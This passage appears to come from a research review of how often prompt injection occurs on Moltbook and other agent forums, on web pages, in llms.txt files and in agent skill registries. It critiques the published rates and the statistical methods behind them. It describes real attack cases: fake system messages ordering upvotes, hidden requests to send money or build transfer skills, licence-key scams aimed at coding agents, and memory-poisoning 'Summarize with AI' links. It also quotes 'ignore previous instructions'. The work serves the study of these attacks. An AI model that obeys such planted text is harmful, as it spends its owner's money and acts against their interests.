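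A researcher who draws individual posts at random from a complete list, and wants the rate for that list alone, doesn't need to adjust for clustering. The ordinary interval is correct even if half the posts are copies. Clustering matters when the researcher samples whole accounts, threads or minutes, or wants to apply the rate to other weeks, in which the busiest spammer may no longer be active.

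Researchers who don't know *ρ* can use a cluster bootstrap. They draw accounts at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original sample, keep all the posts from each drawn account, and calculate the rate. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the calculated rates as the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines this method with the Rogan–Gladen correction in a study of reviews of scientific papers. It resamples whole papers because comments on the same paper are related, drawing 82 papers in each of 10,000 repetitions and varying the classifier's error rates each time.

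The researcher should resample the largest unit within which posts are likely to share a cause. That unit can be the account if each account writes its own injections. If many accounts post the same template, it should be the whole campaign. On the web, it should be at least the host.

The difference can be large. In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) studied fake bank websites reported to PhishTank, a public collection of such reports. Over eight weeks, 18,680 reports, or 52.6% of the total, led to 421 web addresses, because the criminals put a different link in each email to get past spam filters. Moore and Clayton attributed all 421 to one gang. In *How hard can it be to measure phishing?*, Moore and Clayton (2010) were less sure that a single gang was behind so much phishing, since several gangs could have shared equipment and copied each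 other.

A researcher with similar doubts about a spam campaign on Moltbook can calculate the interval both ways. If one campaign accounts for most of the injections, though, about 37% of the bootstrap's redrawn samples will leave it out, and the interval will stretch from near zero to well above the observed rate. It would then be more useful to report the campaign separately and give a rate for everything else.

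### Estimating what two detectors both missed

Checking random unflagged posts takes a lot of labelling when injections are rare. Capture–recapture can produce an estimate with less labelling. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch. If 40% of the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably contains about 40% of all the fish in the lake.

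With two detectors, the calculation is:

total injections ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose that, after people remove the false alarms, a keyword list has found 300 real injections and a language model has found 400, with 120 found by both. The estimated total is 300 × 400 / 120, or 1,000. Together the two detectors found 580, so about 420 were found by neither.

Weaver and Collins (2007), in *Fishing for phishes*, used this method on two lists of phishing sites covering 80 days. They first grouped attempts that behaved alike into scams, because phishers kept changing their links. They estimated that the two lists together had captured about 40% of scams, but 80% of the blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses that phishers used. The estimated completeness of the lists therefore depends on the unit counted.

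The formula assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that an injection found by one is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Two scanners that share keywords break this assumption because they tend to find the same posts. If the overlap in the example were 240 instead of 120, the estimate would fall to 500, even if there were really 1,000 injections. The researcher would conclude that the detectors had missed only 40, when they had missed 540.

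Detectors with nothing in common can also find too many of the same injections, because some injections are easier to find than others. Suppose 500 of 1,000 injections are blatant and 500 are subtle, and each detector independently catches 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each detector finds 500 in total, and 410 of those are found by both, so the estimate is only about 610. Applying the formula to blatant and subtle injections separately would give the correct total of 1,000, but only if the researcher can tell which are which. The estimate also leaves out any injection that neither detector could ever find.

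Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Companies that remove phishing sites for banks don't share their lists with competitors. Moore and Clayton (2010) found that sites lasted 13 hours on average if the bank's own removal company knew about them, and 112 hours if only a competitor did. A site on the first company's list could disappear before anyone else found it, which would reduce the overlap between lists. If one detector is a forum's own spam filter and the other runs on a crawl made a day later, deleted posts would be missing from the crawl and have the same effect.

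When researchers know what share of cases one source covers, they can divide that source's count by that share instead. In *Discovering Phishing Dropboxes Using Email Metadata*, Moore and Clayton estimated how many criminals were behind the 26,900 phishing links that targeted PayPal users in July 2012. They typed invented login details into 170 phishing pages and then searched one email provider's records for them. Details from 28 pages, about 16.4%, had gone to accounts there. They estimated that 20 to 29 criminals used this provider and scaled this up to a total of 122 to 164, although 29 divided by 0.164 is 177.

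A researcher could similarly plant known injections in a private copy of a collection and count how many a scanner finds. The resulting estimate of recall would be accurate only if the planted injections were as hard to find as the real ones.

### Combining many model labels with few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a general way to combine a model's labels for a whole collection with human labels for a small random sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested the method on several real problems, and in every one, a confidence interval that treated the model's labels as correct missed the true value.

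The estimate starts from the human labels and adjusts for any difference between the sample and the collection:

estimate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (model's rate in the collection − model's rate in the sample)

The number *λ* (lambda) sets how much weight the model's labels get. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even when the model is biased, because the same bias affects both of the model's rates and cancels out.

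Suppose a model flags 3% of 200,000 posts, and people label a random sample of 2,000.

| | Injection, according to people | Harmless, according to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 20 | 46 | 66 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 1,931 | 1,934 |
| Total | 23 | 1,977 | 2,000 |

The human labels alone give a rate of 1.15%. The model flagged 3.3% of the sample but only 3% of the collection, so the sample happens to contain slightly too many flagged posts. With *λ* set to 1, the estimate is 1.15% + (3% − 3.3%), or 0.85%. This overcorrects, because most flagged posts are harmless, and the estimate has more than twice the variance of the one from human labels alone.

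The best *λ* here is about 0.3, the difference between the share of flagged posts that are injections (30.3%) and the share of unflagged posts that are (0.16%). It gives an estimate of 1.06% and cuts the variance by about a quarter, as if people had labelled roughly 2,700 posts instead of 2,000. With yes-or-no labels, this gives the same result as the two-stage method, which weights each group's injection rate by its share of the collection. A model that gives each post a probability can improve the estimate further if its probabilities are informative.

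Researchers have to estimate the best *λ* from the human labels, and with few labels the method can do worse than using the human labels alone. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out when this happens. For normally distributed data, the method does at least as well as human labels alone only if the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones is at least 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of human labels. That minimum is about 0.1 for 100 labels and 0.02 for 2,000. The correlation in the example is about 0.5, but injection labels are far from normally distributed. A sample of 100 posts would probably contain one injection or none, which is too few to estimate *λ*.

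This method depends on labelling a random sample of the collection. Suppose people instead label 2,000 posts from the "hot" list, where the model makes fewer mistakes. The model flags 20 of them, and people find 18 injections. With *λ* set to 1, the estimate for the whole collection is 3% + (0.9% − 1%), or 2.9%. If the model and the people disagreed on only four posts, the 95% interval would be about 2.7% to 3.1%, even if the true rate were 1%. Labelling more posts from the "hot" list would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

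Dobi and colleagues therefore check their model on items drawn the same way as the main sample. Weights can't correct a set of posts that users reported or that a security company found interesting, because nobody knows how likely any other post was to be included.

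## How common is it on social networks for agents?

Almost all the measurements come from Moltbook, and they range from about 0.1% to almost 28%, mostly because the researchers counted different things. Simple pattern matching flags possible injections in roughly 1% to 3% of the site's ordinary posts, but nobody has published a check of how many of those are real.

### The published figures

Riegler and Gautam (2026) published one of the earliest counts in *Risk Assessment Report*. They collected 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January, about 45% of the post count that Moltbook then displayed, and found 506 injections (2.6% of the posts collected). They don't describe their detector, but their examples suggest that it matched text patterns. Both researchers helped build the Moltbook Observatory Archive, in which Gautam and colleagues later flagged 0.35% of posts.

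*Agents in the Wild* searched posts and comments from the archive's first nine days for seven types of attack. It found 15,915 instances, or 3.3% of all items, and classed about 590 of them (3.7%) as prompt injection, which is 0.12% of the posts and comments. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) found "action-inducing" language in 18.4% of posts in an early copy of the same archive.

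Three other studies graded posts by how harmful they were. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, used a language model to sort the posts from the first few days into five levels, from safe to malicious. 10a Labs did something similar with a larger sample in *When Agents Talk*. Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the five levels to about 2.5 million posts and comments. The table leaves out Keane's keyword counts because of their errors.

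| Study | Period in 2026 | Items | What it counted | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 28–31 January | 19,802 posts | Injections | Probably text patterns | 2.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues | To 31 January | 44,376 posts | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | Language model | 18.6% (malicious: 1.43%) |
| Manik and Wang | Not stated | 39,026 posts | Action-inducing language | Word list | 18.4% |
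| *Agents in the Wild* | 28 January–5 February | 483,065 posts and comments | Seven types of attack | Text patterns | 3.3% (prompt injection: 0.12%) |
| *When Agents Talk* | 28 January–13 February | 228,684 posts | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | Language model, with expert review of malicious posts | 18.28% (malicious: 1.48%) |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 2,494,810 posts and comments | Toxic, manipulative or malicious items | Similarity to labelled examples | 27.6% (malicious: 7.2%) |
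| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January–14 April | 2,615,098 posts | Injections | 11 regular expressions | 0.35% |

### Why the high figures are not injection rates

Manik and Wang counted a post as action-inducing if it contained any word or phrase from a list that included "use", "run" and "should", so a recipe would qualify. The result is low for such common words, so the real list may be narrower than the published examples suggest. Either way, the list can't separate malicious instructions from helpful ones, and Manik and Wang state that they did not try to infer harmful intent.

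The model labelled 18.6% of posts at the three highest levels, the only ones that Jiang and colleagues count in the harmful-content ratio on their project page. The 27% often attributed to them is the share of posts that the model did not label safe, which also includes the 8.41% labelled "edgy", a level defined as irony, exaggeration or mild provocation "without harm". *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026), for example, misreads the figure, citing Jiang and colleagues as finding that 27% of posts were harmful.

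This total is very close to the 18.28% that 10a Labs found using almost the same definitions. But Jiang and colleagues found 10.4% of posts toxic and 6.7% manipulative, while 10a Labs found 3.7% toxic and 12.9% manipulative. The studies covered different periods, so some of the difference in the mix could be a real change on the site, but the close match between the totals is at least partly luck.

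The 27.6% from Zerhoudi and colleagues doesn't confirm the 27% either, because it leaves out edgy posts. They started from the posts that Jiang and colleagues had labelled, divided the examples of each level into 20 groups, and gave each new text the level of the group it most resembled. Malicious posts were only 1.43% of the examples but had as many groups as safe posts, which probably makes the method assign rare labels too often. It labelled 48% of the posts and comments about economics malicious, compared with 6% of posts on that topic in the original study.

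The examples were also weaker than Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest, because a language model labelled all 44,376 and people labelled only 381. They describe the full set as annotated by two human experts. The model's labels matched the human ones 91.86% of the time, but a random sample of 381 posts would contain only five or six malicious ones, so the match rate is very weak evidence of how well the model recognises them.

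### Malicious posts and injections are different groups

Both studies that used a language model found that about 1.4% or 1.5% of posts were malicious, but that category is too broad to measure prompt injection because it includes scams and leaked private information. The second-largest group of malicious posts that 10a Labs found was false predictions that civilisation will collapse.

The 1.48% also seems to leave out many injections. 10a Labs describes a campaign of 1,884 posts that all carried the same injection, which would be more than half of its 3,378 malicious posts. But the largest group of similar posts in the malicious class, a trading scam, has only about 207 posts (6.13%). Unless 10a Labs removed duplicates before grouping the posts, most of the campaign must have had another label, probably "manipulative". The 1.48% is therefore not an upper limit on the injection rate, and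 its match with Keane's keyword-based rate is a coincidence.

Categories can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Agents in the Wild* gives a post about a flaw in Moltbook's voting system, with working code to exploit it, as its example of prompt injection. By this report's definition, that post is a bug report or a tutorial. The paper's example of "hidden instructions" is a post with an invisible comment asking agents to reply with the word "PINEAPPLE" and their username. This is a clear injection, almost the same as the houseplant post, but the study counted it separately from prompt injection.

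### Putting the injection counts on one footing

Three of the studies searched for roughly the same kinds of text, including phrases addressed to any agent reading the post, fake system messages, and ready-made commands for Moltbook's API. Gautam and colleagues put all of these in one category. *Agents in the Wild* puts the commands in a separate category, "API injection", which contains 61.5% of its attack instances. Its API injection and prompt injection categories together contain about 10,400 instances, or 2.1% of posts and comments.

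The archive's 0.35% rate needs a different adjustment, to exclude token transactions. Ayan found that these made up 62.8% of Moltbook posts over two months, though they were rare in the site's first days. If none of them contained injections, excluding them would raise the archive's rate to about 0.95%.

| Study | Published injection rate | Comparable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 2.6% | 2.6% |
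| *Agents in the Wild* | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| Gautam and colleagues | 0.35% | 0.95% |

The highest published rate in this group is about 21 times the lowest. After the adjustments, it is less than three times the lowest.

These are still counts of matches, and none of the three studies measured how many are false alarms. All three used data from the same collector, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

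The archive's rate may also be too low because moderators may have deleted some injections before the collector saved them. The archive had only 673,127 posts when Jose and colleagues exported it on 5 March. Agents published at most about 35,000 posts a day after that, which could have added 1.4 million by 14 April. At least half a million of the 2.6 million posts must therefore have been published before the export but collected after it.

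The published figures seem to vary mostly because studies use different definitions of what to count. In *Agents in the Wild*, the rate for prompt injection is 1/27 of the rate for all attacks, using the same posts, dates and method. In *When Agents Talk*, the rate for malicious posts is 1/12 of the rate for harmful posts.

The measured count also depends heavily on the detector. A second scan in *Agents in the Wild* looked for attempts to manipulate agents, including phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". It found 5,105 matches, almost nine times the number of instances that the first scan classed as prompt injection in the same data.

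Counting accounts instead of posts has a smaller effect on the rate. In the archive, 1,746 of 175,886 posting accounts (1.0%) published at least one flagged post, while 0.35% of posts were flagged. The account rate is higher because those 1,746 accounts averaged 5.3 flagged posts each, while all posting accounts averaged 14.9 posts each.

### One afternoon in January

The choice of period matters most when a few accounts do most of the posting. 10a Labs traced two campaigns that ran on 31 January to two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which one person probably controlled. The first campaign consisted of 5,295 copies of a message offering "karma for karma" (karma is Moltbook's reputation score), 4,999 of them posted in the minute starting at 16:06 UTC. The second campaign, which carried the injection, began 27 minutes later and included 1,884 posts in several bursts over about three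 and a half hours, with 1,018 in one minute.

Each of the 1,884 posts imitated a hidden system message and contained commands to upvote posts and follow accounts. The fake system message makes them injections rather than ordinary requests for upvotes. They are the largest set of injections on Moltbook that anyone has described individually. Their share of all posts depends almost entirely on the date the count ends.

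| Posts counted | Total | Share from the injection campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, to 31 January | 44,411 | 4.2% |
| *When Agents Talk*, to 13 February | 228,684 | 0.82% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues, to 9 March | 1,312,238 | 0.14% |
| Gautam and colleagues, to 14 April | 2,615,098 | 0.07% |

Only 10a Labs reports having all 1,884 posts, so the other shares show what the campaign would contribute to a complete collection of the same size. For January, that share would exceed the entire 2.6% rate that Riegler and Gautam reported. Their sample had only 60 posts from thehackerman, which suggests that it missed most of the campaign and that their rate is too low for those days. If the archive later recovered all 1,884 posts and its patterns matched them, those posts make up a fifth of the injections it flags in 78 days.

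The "karma for karma" flood probably distorted the harm figures as well. Jiang and colleagues found a group of 4,535 nearly identical posts from one account, which is most likely the same flood. They found that 66.71% of posts were harmful in the hour from 16:00 UTC on 31 January, when the flood took place. A single spammer is a simpler explanation for this than the one on their project page, where they present it as evidence that crowds amplify risk and connect it with agents' discussions of identity and morality.

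If the model labelled every copy harmful, the flood accounts for more than half of the harmful posts in that study, and leaving it out lowers the harmful share from 18.6% to 9.3%. The effect is smaller if the model labelled some copies safe. In the 10a Labs sample, which is about five times as large, leaving out both campaigns lowers the harmful share from 18.3% to 15.6%.

Other kinds of unwanted content on Moltbook also come from few accounts. Jose and colleagues found that 50 agents wrote 49% of the political propaganda in their copy of the archive. Gautam and colleagues classed 14.3% of posts as duplicates, meaning that the same account had reused a title. *Agents in the Wild* found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts, among 13.7% of agents. The largest operation it found published one token command 2,411 times under 136 names. These figures are for spam in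 general, and the share of injections that comes from the busiest accounts is still unknown.

A count of accounts can also hide how few people are responsible. In the 10a Labs data, the third-largest group of malicious posts, which link to cryptocurrency scams, has about 112 posts from 112 accounts. Those accounts could belong to 112 people or to one person using disposable accounts, and the data would look the same.

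### What the injections ask for

Many injections on Moltbook are attempts to get attention, as in the January campaign. Riegler and Gautam also found 28 comments containing commands for the site's API, 17 of them from one account. That account told readers that any hesitation they felt was "trained compliance". One of its comments urged them to act on their feelings and included a command for following the account.

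Other attacks aim to get money. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that used one post to attract agents and other posts to attack them. In the post meant to attract agents, the account claimed that its owner abused it and that it would share the owner's cryptocurrency key in revenge. Its other posts contained text, marked as critical instructions, that told agents to create a skill for transferring cryptocurrency without asking for confirmation. Some agents explained the attack in the comments and warned others not to process the text. Zenity Labs did not verify whether any agent sent money.

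The company also looked at what draws agents to such posts. Discussions of agents becoming conscious or independent attracted many replies, possibly because OpenClaw's standard personality file describes the agent as "becoming someone". Agents also upvoted a post that simply claimed to be popular already. Such bait contains no injection, so a scanner that examines each post separately would miss it and flag only the injection that follows.

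The malicious posts in *When Agents Talk* include attempts to make agents install skills, run commands on their owners' computers or reveal passwords and access keys. Some offer free access to an AI model through the attacker's server, which could then read everything the agent sends and alter the model's answers.

Many of these are solicitations rather than injections. 10a Labs prints seven examples of harmful posts. Four advertise a skill, a service or a membership, one describes a design for a botnet, and one asks other agents for their secret keys. Only the seventh gives an order, demanding that readers run three upvote commands immediately. A count of injections alone would therefore miss much of what could harm an agent's owner.

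### Do attack posts get six times the engagement?

*Agents in the Wild* reports that attack posts received six times the engagement of normal posts, with average scores of 309.3 and 51.3. *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of how agents leak private information, repeats the claim that attack posts attract disproportionate engagement. If this were true of injections, they would make up a much larger share of what agents read than of what is posted. But the comparison covers all seven types of attack, and a few very high scores could explain most of the difference.

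*Agents in the Wild* reports that attack posts averaged 309.3 points and other posts 51.3. It also lists four top-scoring attacks, with scores from 585,886 to 730,718 and a total of about 2.77 million. The paper's other averages can be used to check whether the 309.3 average includes these four. Its 76,359 posts about cryptocurrency averaged 34.3 points and the other 61,126 averaged 96.3, so all posts together had about 8.5 million points. Given that total, the averages for attack posts and other posts imply about 5,600 attack posts with about 1.74 million points between them, which is less than the total for the four listed attacks.

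That is less than the total for the four posts, so at most two of them can be in the attack group, even though the paper labels all four as attacks. If two are, they account for at least three quarters of the group's points, and the remaining attack posts average between 50 and 78 points, much closer to the average of 51.3 for normal posts. If none of the four are in the group, the difference doesn't depend on them, but the paper's calculation leaves out its leading examples.

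The scores are also unreliable. The post with the exploit code, "The Scoreboard is Fake", described how an agent could send 50 votes at once and have more than one count. An anti-human manifesto had 65,306 points in the data Riegler and Gautam collected in January, but 190 in *Agents in the Wild*. The highest score in the archive in mid-April was 8,014, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found no post with more than 7,858 upvotes. Moltbook presumably removed the false votes, or the posts that had them, but some false votes were still in the data behind the sixfold figure.

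The average number of upvotes would be a poor measure even if every vote were real, because a small share of posts gets most of them. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of Moltbook posts had 96.64% of all upvotes. More than half of the posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected had no upvotes, so the median score was zero.

Attack posts also received more comments, 8.0 on average compared with 3.8. The voting flaw can't explain this, but post length might. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85% of posts with at least 500 words received a comment or an upvote, compared with 17% of posts with ten words or fewer. Many of the normal posts were one-line token commands. *Agents in the Wild* found no linear correlation between length and comments, though a few posts with thousands of comments could hide one. A fairer test would compare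 attack posts with harmless posts of similar length from the same day and community, and report medians.

*Got a Secret?* also repeats the claim that social engineering (manipulating the reader by persuasion or deceit) "vastly outperforms" prompt injection. In *Agents in the Wild*, social engineering makes up 31.9% of attack instances and prompt injection 3.7%. Prompt injection and API injection together make up 65.2%, which is more than social engineering. These percentages are shares of the attacks the software found and don't measure how often the attacks worked.

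### Did the rate fall?

*Agents in the Wild* reports that attacks rose to 20% of content on the second day and soon settled at about 4%. These figures cover all types of attack, so they don't show how the rate of prompt injection changed. The early peak may also be based on very few posts. If the first day was 28 January, the second day had only about 400 posts, and 20% of those would be about 80.

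The two counts from the Observatory's researchers cover a longer period. The rate was 2.6% in the first days. If the patterns were similar, it was at most about 0.34% from February to mid-April, or 0.9% without token transactions. The arrival of transactions therefore explains only part of the fall, since the rate fell by about two thirds even without them. Agents also seem to have published fewer injections in total. Riegler and Gautam found about 170 a day in a sample of less than half the posts, while the archive has at most 120 a day for the later period.

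Changes to Moltbook's instructions also affect the rate. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by 48% when the site rewrote its heartbeat file around 1 March and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Spammers' scripts don't read that file, so if scripts published most of the injections, the rate could have almost doubled that week without any additional attacks.

Gautam and colleagues found no break in daily post volume around 10 March, the date they give for Meta's purchase. They don't report separate injection rates for before and after the purchase, but other researchers could calculate them because the archive records when each post appeared. The comparison would cover only the first five weeks of Meta's ownership.

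The archive's injection rate, based on data up to 14 April, appears to be the latest published for Moltbook. The site continued after that, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, revised in October 2026, gives no injection rate for the more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments it covers. It counts about 185,000 active agents, only slightly more than the 175,886 posting accounts in the archive, which had 2.6 million posts. The two crawls differ, but this suggests that most of the later posts came from existing accounts. It is unclear whether Moltbook was still running in December.

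Even less is known about other networks. Keane's comparison of Moltbook with similar sites is probably unreliable. Newer forums have opened since, including 1F916, which Rheingold (2026) shared in August. It has no accounts or logins and identifies each participant by a key. According to its front page, nothing stops humans from posting by hand. No one seems to have measured its injection rate. If one person can create any number of keys, a rate per participant would reveal even less about the number of attackers than it does on Moltbook.

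## How common is it on web pages and in the tools agents install?

Researchers have confirmed prompt injections on about eight in every million web pages, a far lower rate than any published for Moltbook. In the largest surveys of skill registries, researchers confirmed that between 0.3% and 1% of skills were malicious, but many of those contain ordinary malware rather than text meant to hijack an agent.

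### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the pages that Common Crawl collected in October 2025 and confirmed 12,075 prompt injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages. The affected pages were on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about 11 hosts per million. These figures are lower bounds, because the search would miss injections with unfamiliar wording, in most other languages, or on cloaked pages.

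On Moltbook, the Observatory archive's patterns flag 0.35% of posts, or about 3,500 per million. Nobody has reviewed those matches, so the fairest comparison is with all 20,350 web pages that matched a phrase before review. That is 17 pages per million, about 1/200 of the Moltbook rate. The two sets of patterns differ, so the comparison is rough, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. People who post on Moltbook know that agents will read their posts, while most web pages are meant for people.

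The study's abstract gives higher totals, about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, alongside the figure of 1.2 billion URLs. Dividing these totals by the number of URLs overstates the rate, because the extra 3,312 injections came from the Censys and Shodan scans, which have no count of clean servers. Including them would raise the page rate to 9.8 per million and the host rate to 82 per million, seven times the host rate from Common Crawl alone.

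About half of the hosts in the combined collection (1,018 of 2,042) have the same injection, with identical wording that instructs a model to return a fixed piece of text indefinitely. Almost the same number, 1,017, send an HTTP header named X-LLM. One operator or piece of software is probably responsible for nearly all of them.

### Who puts injections on web pages, and why

Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl pages. Another 17.6% came from people who supply content to someone else's site. The remaining 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions. These are most like an injection on Moltbook, because a stranger writes them on a site that someone else runs. They appeared on 127 pages, or about one page in nine million. The rate among pages that have comments must be higher, but the study doesn't count those pages separately.

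The combined collection contains 363 wording templates, and 54 of them cover 95% of the injections. The most common one, found on 2,722 pages, is a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Five of the ten most common templates appear on only one or two hosts each. There are at most six of these hosts, but they could account for up to 3,368 of the 11,722 pages, so the page rate could change a lot if a crawl missed a few sites.

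Khodayari and colleagues also sorted the injections by purpose. One injection can have several purposes, so the numbers in the table add up to more than the total of 15,387.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model's work | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
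| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The study classes disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but the two overlap heavily. Of the 2,042 hosts in total, 1,864 are in one group and 1,795 in the other, so at least 1,617 must be in both. A site operator who tells visiting models to output random numbers is probably trying to spoil the data that scrapers collect. Some bot-detection text also has a practical purpose, such as spotting job applicants who let an AI fill in the form.

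Clear attacks on an agent's owner are much rarer. Besides the 13 attempts to steal data, the researchers found 157 injections containing destructive commands, such as a command to delete a database. Together these appeared on at most 151 pages. Even if all those pages had come from Common Crawl, the rate would be about one page in eight million.

An agent's chance of reading an injection also depends on where it browses and what its software passes to the model. Khodayari and colleagues found that injection rates were lower on the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond the top 100,000, so an agent that mostly visits popular sites should meet fewer injections than the page rate implies. Job, shopping and web-hosting sites had raised rates even at some of the higher ranks. Nearly half of the injections in the Common Crawl pages were in HTTP headers, which never reach the model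 if the agent's software passes on only the page itself.

### Is the number growing?

Many of the injections were already in place before October 2025. Khodayari and colleagues found 8,620 copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive from about a year earlier, and 65.8% of them already contained an injection. For copies from three months earlier, the share was 93.1%.

This doesn't show whether injections became more common, because the researchers started from pages that had one in October. The comparison leaves out pages whose injections disappeared during the year. Such losses could be common, because when the researchers reopened the pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone (1,583 of 4,608). Some had been in job advertisements that had closed, and others may only have seemed to be gone because the site showed the automated browser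 a different page.

Google measured change more directly by repeating one scan on several Common Crawl snapshots. It reported a 32% relative rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but didn't publish the number of detections. The rise could have been from 25 detections to 33, or from 25,000 to 33,000. With counts as small as 25 and 33, a rise at least that large would happen nearly one time in five even if the underlying rate hadn't changed.

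The number of detections also depends on the size of the snapshots, which Google describes as containing two to three billion pages each. If one had 2.2 billion and the next 2.9 billion, detections would rise by 32% even at a constant rate per page. Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this.

The 32% rise in Google's malicious category probably started from a small base. The category covers data theft and destructive commands, the same two kinds of attack that Khodayari and colleagues found on at most 151 pages. A 32% rise from 151 would be about 50 pages, and the average affected host in their Common Crawl data had 34, so one or two site operators could have caused a rise of that size. Google found that most of the malicious examples came from individual site owners who seemed to be running experiments or pranks. Its scan is some evidence of growing interest in these attacks, but it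 can't show how likely an agent is to encounter one.

Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid crawlers, so it contains little social media. Google said it would study social media separately, and that study would be a better comparison for Moltbook than one of static web pages.

Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which gives language models a short guide to the site. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) searched 584,107 of these files and their longer versions for instructions aimed at the model. The scanning software put ten in its most severe category. The researchers read all ten and found that six were false alarms, including an engineer's articles about how language models work.

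The other four were real, but none looked like a serious attack. One belonged to a security researcher collecting evidence of vulnerable systems, one was a joke about corrupting crawlers' logs, and the other two were instructions to become a catgirl and to bark like a dog and fetch another file. Four in 584,107 is about 7 per million, close to the rate for web pages, but with so few cases the 95% interval is about 2 to 18 per million.

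The rate depends heavily on what counts as injection. Another 102 files contained promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the company's product or never mention its competitors. Khodayari and colleagues count similar text on web pages as injection, and adding these files would raise the rate to about 180 per million. A further 3,793 files contained mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, which is close to what the file is for.

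Few agents seem to read llms.txt files. Common Crawl cites a study by the marketing software company Ahrefs in which 97% of the files it tracked were never requested.

### What security companies see

Security companies' telemetry can include short-lived pages that no public archive has saved, or pages that show an injection only to certain visitors. But the companies rarely publish how many pages they checked, and they sell protection against the attacks they describe.

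*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases in detail. The most elaborate was a scam page selling "military glasses". Its code contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the page as an advertisement. Unit 42 called this the first known case of its kind outside a laboratory, but knew of no confirmed success against a real advertisement checker.

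Among the detections in the same article, the most common purpose was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). The article gives no total, but these shares are very close to six, three and two out of 21, so they may describe only a few pages.

The injections Unit 42 detected are very different from those in the web crawl. Destructive commands made up only about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, compared with 14.2% at Unit 42. Visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's telemetry, at 37.8%, while only 1.5% of the crawl study's injections were confirmed as visible. The categories don't match exactly, but differences this large suggest that the company's detections don't represent the web as a whole well.

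Forcepoint, another security company, searched live websites for phrases such as "If you are an LLM". Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten of the results. One page, also among Unit 42's cases, contains instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Another contains a hidden request for AI summaries to credit the blog's author and repeat the word "cows". Sewani labels this "attribution hijacking", although the blogger is asking for credit for their own work.

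A third page tells agents to send users to a particular website and then "Stop here". Sewani describes this technique as one of the most widely deployed. Khodayari and colleagues found a template with the same instruction and ending on 359 pages, but all were on one host, probably the same site. Sewani also takes shared wordings as a sign of organised tools, but copying would explain them equally well, since the best-known attack phrases appear in many articles. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

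Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* contains better evidence of coordination. An attacker disguised a website as the documentation for a Python library and used hidden text to tell coding agents that they needed to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar website. One of those websites, designed to make agents buy running shoes, is also in Unit 42's list. Cases that look independent in a list can therefore have the same author.

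The scam also accepted cryptocurrency, and its wallet had received payments. Those payments were larger than the amount the site asked for, so they may have come from earlier scams and don't show that any agent paid.

Ordinary businesses use similar methods. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons with hidden instructions in their links. Clicking one opens an AI assistant with a prompt to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. A scan for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would miss them because they contain no instruction to disregard anything.

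### Malicious skills

A malicious skill falls outside the working definition of an injection attempt because the owner has agreed to let the agent follow it, so surveys of skills count malicious skills instead of injections. The danger is still similar, since an owner who installs something like a calendar tool hasn't agreed to let it steal passwords.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) distinguishes two ways a skill can do harm. It can include a malicious script (the code channel) or harmful text that the agent reads and follows (the instruction channel). Only the instruction channel resembles prompt injection, but most headline figures combine the two.

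The highest rate comes from Koi Security's audit of 2,857 skills on ClawHub. According to *SkillSieve* (2026), the audit found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which belonged to a campaign called ClawHavoc. Two later surveys were much larger. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned seven registries, and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) scanned a copy of ClawHub from 20 April.

| Survey | Skills scanned | How it confirmed them | Malicious skills |
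|---|---|---|---|
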